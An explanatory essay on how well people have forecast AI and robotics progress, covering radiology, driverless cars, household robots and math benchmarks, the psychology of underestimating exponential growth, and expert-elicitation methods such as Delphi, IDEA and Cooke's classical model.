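Computer vision improved sharply in 2012, when a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group entered ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses did not include the right label for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with 26 percent for the next-best entry. By 2015 the best entry's error rate was below 4 percent, while a person who had practiced the task had an error rate of about 5 percent.

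In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. His forecast about accuracy has held up much better than his advice about training. By January 2020 McKinney and colleagues at Google had reported, in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, that their system read mammograms more accurately than any of six radiologists in a test. Hinton's five-year estimate was therefore about right for at least one narrow task.

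Radiology has continued to grow. Mousa (2025), in *The Algorithm Will See You Now*, reports that US training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48 percent higher than in 2015. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also teach, choose which scans to do, and talk to patients and other doctors. Hospitals must also decide who is responsible for a missed tumor, however accurate the model is. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his statement had been too broad, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

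### Cars, from doubt to promises

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They described a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic, and found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules for doing so. In March 2004, the best entrant in a US military-sponsored desert race for driverless vehicles covered less than eight miles of a roughly 140-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody could write the rules, but cars could learn much of the task from data.

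After that, forecasts became far too optimistic. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. The Pew Research Center (2014) published experts' expectations for AI and robots in 2025, and one professor expected them to have a role in long-distance driving. Ford promised in 2016 to mass-produce taxis without steering wheels by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020.

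In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) tracks 20 such predictions by senior executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those had come true, either on time or later.

One reason is that a successful drive reveals little about safety. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was safer than human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $r$, this chance has to be no more than 5 percent:

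$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r}$$

Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so $n$ is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Developers can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but a Go program is faster and safer to test, because a match can be played in an afternoon and a loss hurts no one.

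Driverless taxis now exist. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, about three years later than Brin predicted. By the start of 2026 it operated in five US cities, and according to The Robot Report (2026) it had begun offering freeway trips to selected riders in San Francisco and Phoenix. By the end of February it had opened to some riders in five more cities. Amazon's Zoox had small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco, while Tesla's paying customers in Austin still rode with a safety monitor.

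But these cars sometimes need human help. When a power failure knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, stopped Waymos blocked intersections. The cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm this, and the requests piled up. Brooks therefore doesn't consider the service driverless in the sense the executives promised.

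Brooks's own forecasts are harder to score because the result depends on whether a car that gets remote help counts as driverless. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo had a very similar service in San Francisco by 2024, so Brooks's date was eight years too late if remote help is allowed. If it isn't, the prediction still stands, and the executives' predictions all still count as failures.

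Forecasts for the next few years are more moderate. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in LEAP expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from well under 1 percent in late 2024. Brooks thinks it unlikely that driverless taxis will reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Both forecasts could be right, since a few big cities account for many of the trips.

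### Laundry, LEGO and a 5-kilometer race

The researcher surveys included three tasks for robots, with unusually clear descriptions. The table gives their 50 percent dates.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | 2027 | Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, but slowly or in familiar settings |
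| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialized hardware | Late 2024 | 2027 | Robots build small designs from a few types of brick |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Early 2028 | 2032 | Pace reached in April 2026, though not in a race against people |

Only about 30 researchers answered each question in 2016. Grace and colleagues give the medians as 5.6, 8.4 and 11.8 years from the survey. (Alexander lists 2026 for both the LEGO set and the race, but the survey's own table implies the dates above.)

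The laundry forecast was too early. In 2022 respondents still put the task about five years away, as others had in 2016, so the expected date had slipped by nearly six years. Respondents in 2023 again expected it within ten years, and Grace and colleagues report that they put the wiring of a new home 17 years away. The LEGO forecast was also too early, by two years so far. Carnegie Mellon University's LegoGPT, announced in 2025, can design a small model from a written description and have two robot arms build it, but it uses only eight kinds of standard brick. A large commercial set has hundreds of different parts, some flexible or very small.

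Running improved much faster. At Beijing's first half marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, the winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed battery changes. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds. It averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometers, faster than the men's road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds for a single 5-kilometer race. The robots ran on a separate track beside the human runners, so a strict reading of the milestone might still require a head-to-head race. Without that requirement, robots reached the milestone about two years earlier than the 2016 forecast predicted and six years earlier than the 2022 one did.

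Robots' household skills have also improved faster than at least one specialist expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 chores as a challenge for humanoid robots, including using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected the hardest to take a year to a year and a half. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 in about three months. Holson had assumed that spreading peanut butter or turning a key would need a sense of touch. The robot instead used a camera near its fingers to judge force from how things bent.

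Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. The remaining obstacle is reliability. A robot that can do a task might fail with a different table, different lighting or an unfamiliar sock. People train the robot by remotely guiding it through a task hundreds of times, and Holson says each step toward handling more varied conditions seems to need about ten times as much data.

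Two results from November 2026 show how far robots have come. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a trial in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. If that is the chance of handling one part correctly, and failures are independent, the robot would get through 17 parts in a row about half the time. That is impressive for a trial, but a factory would still need someone nearby to deal with failures. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It scored 100 percent on a difficult reasoning test that month, although with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

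Videos make it easy to overestimate robots, because a person may be controlling them remotely. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* excludes remotely controlled and scripted machines from its assessment of autonomy, and therefore most industrial robots now in use.

### Forecasts for the next decade of robotics

LEAP's three descriptions of AI in 2030 include household robots, and even the baseline assumes abilities that other forecasters dispute. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* compares the baseline with a forecast by a 2020 and 2021 expert panel that machines could, within ten years, take over 47 percent of the time spent washing dishes. It also cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst with a record of optimism about robots, who thinks a general-purpose humanoid for household chores needs about another decade of progress.

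Metaculus asked whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000 will be commercially available before 2030. Its 112 forecasters gave this a 74 percent chance. A robot could meet that description without handling dishes reliably, so the forecast is compatible with Jonas's.

Brooks, who is more skeptical, published a scorecard of dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every year since. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no affordable robot would be able to get around almost any US home before 2035. In 2025 he added that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories, and he doubts one chief executive's forecast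 that 10 percent of US households will have one by 2030.

Brooks thinks the predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He predicted, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 10 percent. But many of the predictions say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they can fail only if the event comes early. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside every item would have a nearly perfect score by now without having provided any useful information. The scorecard is good evidence that the executives were too optimistic, but weaker evidence that Brooks's dates are accurate.

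### Does hardware explain the difference?

A popular explanation is that AI masters software tasks early and physical tasks late. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to get computers to pass adult reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Automation also spreads more slowly in physical work, even after a machine can do the task. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that software can be copied, while every robot has to be manufactured.

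The 2016 survey is the fairest test of this idea because the same population of researchers predicted dates for both kinds of task at the same time. AI wrote good school essays several years before the predicted date, whereas folding laundry and assembling LEGO were late. But the race was early, Angry Birds was late despite needing no hardware, and three physical tasks are a very small sample. Software can also be 30 years late when neither the methods nor the computers exist, as with Simon's chess forecast.

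The contrast fits these cases better when it is about reliability. A robot in a race has to finish a known route once, while a driverless taxi or home robot has to cope every day with whatever it meets, near people it could injure. Machines do well where someone has simplified their surroundings. Amazon, for example, had deployed a million robots by 2025, mostly in warehouses it designed around them. Radiology also fits, because reading a scan in a test is far easier than taking responsibility for a patient, although both involve software.

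A lack of data has also slowed progress in robot dexterity. Language models learned from text people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands move. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) says the pace of robotics depends partly on the supply of good training data. If developers find a cheap source, such as ordinary video, dexterity could improve suddenly, and forecasters who had learned to expect slow progress would predict the improvement too late. Holson's experience may be an early sign of this.

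### Which predictions survive

Memorable misses get more publicity here too, so none of this gives a reliable estimate of how often forecasters are too early or too late. Someone in 1957 who expected a computer chess champion in 40 years would have been right, but people would have had little reason to quote the forecast. Even Armstrong and Sotala's collection contains only statements that somebody published and somebody else later found.

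Different motives may also explain some of the apparent difference between driving and Go. Many of the driving promises came from executives with cars to sell and investors to reassure, while the Go forecasts came from a programmer and an astrophysicist with nothing to gain. And without a stated probability, a missed date may have been only a guess that a journalist coaxed out of the speaker. Coulom told *Wired* in the same answer that he did not like making predictions. Specialists who felt the same way and declined to answer left no forecasts to score.

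## Why forecasters expect too little

Forecasters predicted dates that were too late for language, mathematics and Go, but too early for driverless cars and folding laundry. A general tendency to expect too little can't explain both errors, so the causes must be more specific. The evidence for these causes comes partly from laboratory experiments and partly from forecasters' written accounts of their own reasoning.

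### Judging compound growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a few figures from an exponentially growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. A typical series in this research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one number per year, each about 2.7 times the last. Five years later the figure should be 22,026.

People's answers are usually far too low, and they fit a simple rule. If the quantity really multiplies by $e^b$ each year, people continue it as if the multiplier were

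$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the growth rate they take into account and $\alpha$ is their general willingness to name large numbers. According to Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, $\beta$ in the 1975 experiments was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. If $\alpha$ is 1, a $\beta$ of 0.20 shrinks the multiplier from 2.7 to 1.2, and the answer for the series above comes to about 400. Adding the last year's increase of 93 five times over would give 613, so this person falls short of even a straight line.

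Extrapolating one year at a time doesn't help, because people apply the same small multiplier at every step. More data makes their forecasts worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as large as those from students who saw three. They seem to have judged growth from the gaps between neighboring numbers, which are smaller when the same growth is divided into more steps. If AI forecasters do the same, someone who follows every new model could expect less growth than someone who checks once a year.

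The bias also appears in household finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) uses it to explain why people underestimate both an investment's future value and the interest rate on a loan. More-biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the bias matters when people have their own money at stake.

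*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which both laypeople and experts underestimated growth, though experts did so by less. Econlib (2009) quotes results from research that year in which participants estimated the total growth from 5 percent a year over 25 years. The correct answer was 238.64 percent, and about nine in ten participants guessed too low. Only 10 to 15 percent guessed between half and double the correct answer, even though that range includes 125 percent, the result of simply adding 5 percent 25 times.

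A real epidemic gave a similar result. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts were more accurate than even the most numerate quarter of the public, but they substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would be by the end of the year.

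### Better charts and doubling times

On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, exponential growth is a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic chart, estimates were about right when cases grew by an average of 31 percent a day. At 36 percent or more, estimates were too low on both logarithmic and ordinary charts. The logarithmic chart helped mainly when the ordinary chart's axis was so tall that the early growth looked flat.

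*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) also found that a logarithmic scale and greater knowledge of mathematics each reduced the bias. But logarithmic charts are easy to misread. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), people made more mistakes reading values off a logarithmic chart than off an ordinary one. On one question about growth, they guessed too high, while people using the ordinary chart guessed too low.

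People also underestimate growth less when it is described by its doubling time. The experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) described one epidemic in two ways. Among people told that cases grew by 26 percent a day, 90 percent underestimated the outcome, and the median answer was 15,000 when the truth was about a million. Among people told that cases doubled every three days, 67 percent underestimated it, and the median answer was 256,000, still only about a quarter of the true figure.

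These studies show the errors people make in short tasks when they can see the growth rate and rely mostly on intuition. They don't show how much of the error in AI forecasts has the same cause. AI forecasters can use a spreadsheet, although *Misperception of Exponential Growth* points out that a calculator corrects only arithmetic, not a misunderstanding of the problem. A direct test would randomly assign forecasters to see the same AI record on either an ordinary or a logarithmic chart, then compare their answers.

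The revenue forecasts for 2025 suggest that forecasters often expect too little even when they account for compounding. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so they were already thinking in multiples. Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold. These forecasters had to estimate the multiplier themselves, whereas the students in the experiments could find it in the material they were given.

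### Scores that follow an S-curve

Benchmark scores can't grow exponentially for long, because they stop at 100 percent. They tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Converting each score $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, turns a regular S-curve into a straight line. On this scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big as one from 10 to 18.5 percent. Todd admits not fully appreciating this in early 2025, and so taking a rise from 2 to 4 percent as a sign that a score of 10 percent would next rise to 12 percent.

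FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The best score rose from 2 percent when the benchmark appeared in November 2024 to 40 percent at the end of 2025, about 13 months later. That is 2.9 points a month, and another eight and a half months at this pace gives 65 percent in mid-September 2026. In log-odds, the score rose from −3.89 to −0.41, or 0.27 a month. Extending that trend over the same period gives 1.87, or 87 percent. The reported score by September was 94 percent.

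The example makes the log-odds scale look better than it should, because the result depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI announced o3 only a month after the benchmark appeared, and a forecaster could just as reasonably start from o3's score, using either OpenAI's measurement or Epoch AI's lower one.

| Starting score in late 2024 | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds |
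|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 65% | 87% |
| 18.7% (o3, measured by Epoch AI) | 55% | 59% |
| 24% (o3, measured by OpenAI) | 51% | 53% |

With o3 as the start, the two scales give nearly the same forecast, about 40 points too low. Progress in 2026 was faster than in 2025 on every version. Straight-line extrapolation doesn't fully explain LEAP's forecast of 75 percent by 2030, because all six lines in the table pass 75 percent by early 2028. The panelists didn't have the end-of-2025 score, but they must also have expected progress to slow, or given the matter little thought.

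S-curve reasoning can also make forecasts too high. Some AI Digest respondents argued that a score of 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of the curve, and predicted a score of about 90 percent. The actual score was 80.9 percent. Epoch AI thought their arguments were sound and was puzzled that the score wasn't higher, since various models had together solved 87 percent of the problems.

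### Hedging between an old trend and a new one

Todd considers another reason more important. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. For instance, Todd predicted that the record score on FrontierMath would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, and it passed that a year early.

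A forecast can be too low without being unreasonable. Suppose a quantity used to double every year but has recently begun to quadruple every year. In two years it will have grown 4-fold if the old pace returns and 16-fold if the new one lasts. A forecaster who thinks these equally likely might predict 8-fold growth, and will be wrong by a factor of two either way. Forecasters who hedge this way all depend on the same trend, so if the faster pace lasts, their forecasts for that year will all be too low.

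Hedging is a real bias only if forecasters keep expecting a slowdown after repeated accelerations. There have been too few accelerations to be sure that they do, and there were serious arguments for a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data and found that its steepest point had already passed. They meant this to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to serve as a rigorous forecast. Their February paper looks worse after METR's spring measurements, in which the record time horizon at 80 percent reliability doubled.

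Forecasters outside AI also stick to old trends for too long, which can make their estimates too high as well as too low. A commenter on Cotra's 2023 post gave the example of the US Department of Transportation, saying its estimates were consistently too high.

Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting better since. For example, Todd forecast that AI would handle six-hour software tasks at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, while most people expected about three hours. In October, Todd thought the forecast was on track. This is one person's self-graded record, but it suggests that forecasters can learn to avoid these errors.

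### Not knowing what AI can already do

Some forecasts start too low because forecasters underestimate what AI can already do. In the clearest case, biologists and other experts were still expecting AI to reach a virology score it had already passed. Epoch AI found milder cases in the AI Digest survey. Some of the lower forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from 55 percent because the organizers had not yet added o3's score of 72 percent. On OSWorld, pessimists argued that language models struggle with images, apparently unaware that software can do much of that test without using images of the screen.

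A wrong starting point is easier to fix than the other causes, since the organizer only has to supply the current figure. But forecasters don't necessarily use that figure well. When o3's FrontierMath score became public, the AI Digest respondents' forecasts went from far too low to somewhat too high.

Forecasters can also know the scores on a test without knowing what it involves. In 2021 they had reason to think MATH was very hard, since the computer science students who tried it scored between 40 and 90 percent. But those students had an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. In another comment on Cotra's post, Matthew Barnett described downloading the problems and finding that many, perhaps most, only required plugging numbers into a known method.

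### Hard for people, or impossible for present methods

LEAP asks its panelists to explain their forecasts, and in the first three surveys the experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words. LEAP's summary of their reasons on the Millennium problems shows how panelists arrived at low forecasts. One mathematician wrote that gifted students solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Others wrote that Millennium problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", which language models could not supply without "entirely new architectures". Another argued that training a model to surpass experts might be a different problem from training it to match them, because someone has to create tasks with answers a computer can reward.

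Several panelists pointed to Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, where AI was solving fewer than 10 percent of the problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised Tier 4. The panelists were right about what AI could do in 2025 but wrong to expect the same limits to hold for years.

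Many low forecasters also pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance of another solution between September 2025 and the end of 2027 is about 9 percent, rising to about 19 percent by the end of 2030. The median expert's forecasts for a solution involving AI were 10 and 20 percent. So the panel thought a solution involving AI was about as likely as any solution had been before AI could help. The match may be a coincidence. Some panelists gave low numbers because the prize rules are slow, and the forecast for 2040 was 60 percent, well above the 46 percent that the historical rate implies.

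Similar reasoning appears in the Cybench forecasts, which were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found that some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were, without explaining how that led to a number or considering how scores on other benchmarks had risen. Others expected companies to hide high scores on a hacking test, which is a misjudgment about publicity rather than AI's abilities.

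Judging problems by how hard they are for humans can also make people too optimistic. One Epoch AI researcher expected the score on FrontierMath to pass 50 percent in 2025, and considered even 75 percent reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. The score reached only 40.7 percent. The levels were a poor guide to what AI could solve, partly because models could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

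These explanations are useful, but forecasters may write down a reason that justifies a number they had already picked. LEAP's summary also uses "many" or "several" instead of counts, so it doesn't show which reason caused the most error.

### Bad luck, leaked questions and reputation

Forecasters might have reasoned well and been unlucky. The paper that introduced MATH said that larger models alone would not be enough and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Google found a better method within 18 months. Google's paper also mentioned an earlier unpublished score of about 20 percent, which was higher than the public record and which outside forecasters could not have known about.

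A good forecaster still leaves room for discoveries nobody can name yet, and the 2021 group left almost none. If luck alone explained the errors, we would expect progress to fall short of forecasts about as often as it exceeded them. So far, benchmark forecasts have been far too low for 2022, nearly right for 2025 and apparently too low for 2026, but three years are not enough to rule out luck.

Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the errors in the spending forecasts. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued that training costs could not keep rising for many more years and that a shortage of text would keep models small. Cotra predicted a steep rise in spending in August 2023, before most of it had happened, though she had an extra year of news to draw on.

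Test questions that leaked into the training data may have made particular scores rise faster than AI's abilities, but leaks don't explain why AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models had seen some of that benchmark's problems in training. This is the best-documented leak, yet it affected the only benchmark in the AI Digest survey on which forecasters expected too much. (OpenAI also found tests that rejected correct solutions, which would hold scores down.) AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 can't be explained by a leak, because the problem had no known solution.

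Experts may also give cautious forecasts to protect their reputations, since bold forecasts attract ridicule. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Todd recalls readers dismissing a forecast of fast progress as company hype. But researchers who answer a survey alongside thousands of others don't risk their reputations, and their forecasts were often too late as well.

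Group pressure may matter more. A commenter on Cotra's post had found that superforecasters tend to defer to one another, and thought their low forecasts of training costs reflected groupthink. The tournament's experts started with higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion, but they might have found the arguments convincing. To tell caution from honest belief, someone would have to collect both named and anonymous forecasts from the same people.

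### Which causes fit robots and cars

A habit of underestimating compound growth would also make forecasts about robots too late, so it doesn't explain why driverless cars were promised too early. The one small exception is that people with this habit could expect too much of a technology while it is still growing from almost nothing. In an experiment in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates rose in nearly a straight line, so they were too high on the first three days and too low on the last two.

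Forecasters also predict later dates when they believe that present methods can't do a task. That belief misled people about mathematics, but it would have improved their forecasts for driverless cars. Out-of-date knowledge usually makes forecasts too late as well, although a misleading video of a robot can make them too early.

The S-curve fits both kinds of error. In log-odds, going from 50 to 90 percent reliability is about as big a step as going from 90 to 99, or from 99 to 99.9. If progress is steady on that scale and the first step takes three years, the next two will take a little over three years each. Someone who thinks in percentages will be too pessimistic about a test score of 2 percent, and too optimistic about a car that handles 90 percent of situations, because the car looks nearly finished.

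The errors are explained even better if forecasters judge a task by how hard it is for people. Far more people can fold a shirt than win a mathematics competition, so the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected laundry robots in about 2022 and Putnam-level mathematics in 2050. AI reached the Putnam level in 2025, but the laundry milestone has not yet been met. Angry Birds and LEGO are also easy for people and came later than expected, while Go and running 5 kilometers at record pace are hard and came earlier. These cases are few, and it is easy to fit a pattern to known results. Chess is an exception, because Simon's forecast was 30 years too early even though few games are harder for people.

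## Weighting experts by tested calibration

Experts on the same panel often predict dates many years apart for the same milestone, so some must be closer to the truth than others. If analysts could identify the more accurate experts in advance, they could improve the group forecast by giving them more weight. Structured expert judgment is the name for formal procedures that question experts and combine their answers. Volcano observatories and public-health agencies use them when data are scarce and a decision can't wait. Some procedures try to improve the experts' answers through discussion, while others test the experts and give the best performers the most weight.

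### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the early Cold War. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, which each answers alone. The facilitator then shares an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the facilitator usually takes the median as the group's answer. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one, and the famous one change their mind without embarrassment.

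Experts can agree and still be wrong. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of treatment for a childbirth injury, criticizes the Delphi method for trying to remove uncertainty by making experts agree.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of the Delphi method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how it works in practice. Experts first study the background material and privately give estimates with written reasons. They then see a summary of everyone's answers and discuss it, mainly to share evidence and check whether they read the question the same way, not to reach agreement. Afterward, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically.

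Under IDEA, each expert gives four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) explains that this reduces the errors people make when asked directly for, say, a 90 percent range. Analysts can then rescale every expert's range to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert's best guess for a milestone is 2030 and they are 60 percent confident in a range of 2028 to 2034, their 90 percent range would be one and a half times as wide, from 2027 to 2036.

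Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried a quick version of IDEA on an AI risk in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25 percent chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a language model that could solve puzzles from the Cybench benchmark up to a given difficulty. For each of five puzzles, they had seven and a half minutes to read and answer alone, five to compare and discuss answers, and two and a half to revise. Their average estimate was 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve nearly the whole benchmark. The experts disagreed widely. Only seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two people's answers because they had misread the question.

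Discussion usually helps a little. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of Delphi experiments found that Delphi groups beat a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, though, and a group can more easily correct one member's mistake about a known fact than a belief that all its members share. In the 2022 tournament, months of discussion seem to have made the experts' forecasts of AI training costs worse.

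### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. In this method, the analyst tests the experts instead of relying on them to persuade each other. Along with the real questions, the experts answer about ten or more seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (the answer was 200).

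For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, 5 percent of true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th and 50th, 45 percent between the 50th and 95th, and 5 percent above the 95th. The calibration score measures how well the observed shares fit the expected ones:

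$$C = 1 - F_{\chi^2_3}\big(2N\,I(s;p)\big), \qquad I(s;p)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of seed questions, $s_k$ is the share of true answers that fell in bin $k$, and $p_k$ is the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. $I(s;p)$ is the relative entropy, which is zero if the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. $F_{\chi^2_3}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, because any three of the four shares determine the last. $C$ is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

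Suppose an expert who expects slow AI progress answers ten seed questions about benchmark scores.

| Where the true score fell | Expected share | Observed share | Contribution to relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 0.1 | −0.150 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| Above the 95th | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.832 |

The contributions add up to 0.734. Multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of 14.7, which corresponds to a calibration score of about 0.002. Nearly all the penalty comes from the four scores above the 95th percentile, where a calibrated expert would expect one at most. An expert who made the mirror-image mistake, with four scores below the 5th percentile, would also get 0.002. Like the Brier score, the calibration score doesn't show the direction of the error.

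An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores information:

$$\bar I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10 percent at each end. An expert's bin $k$ on question $i$ covers a fraction $r_{ik}$ of this extended range. If the extended range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives percentiles of 20, 30 and 50 scores 0.86 for information, and one who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

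An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w_e \propto C_e\,\bar I_e \ \text{ if } C_e \ge \alpha, \qquad w_e = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The group's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting group forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keeps the value whose forecast scores best. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits this rule to a colleague, Simon French, and adds that another practitioner, Willy Aspinall, sets the cut-off low enough that every expert keeps some weight.

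In practice, an expert's weight depends almost entirely on calibration. Suppose the expert in the example gives very narrow ranges and has an information score of 2, while a second expert has an information score of only 0.8. If the true answers fall in the second expert's four bins one, four, five and zero times, that expert's calibration score is 0.68, and the first expert gets less than 1 percent of the weight even without a cut-off. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, only two of nine participants had calibration scores above 0.05, and together they received 93 percent of the weight. Both were surgical residents, still in training. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that experts with more citations or higher status do not tend to be better forecasters.

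### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 44 of the first 45 studies, the weighted forecast scored better than one that gave every expert equal weight. But the forecasts were scored on the seed questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the comparison used the method's own score, calibration multiplied by information, which may have favored the weighted forecast.

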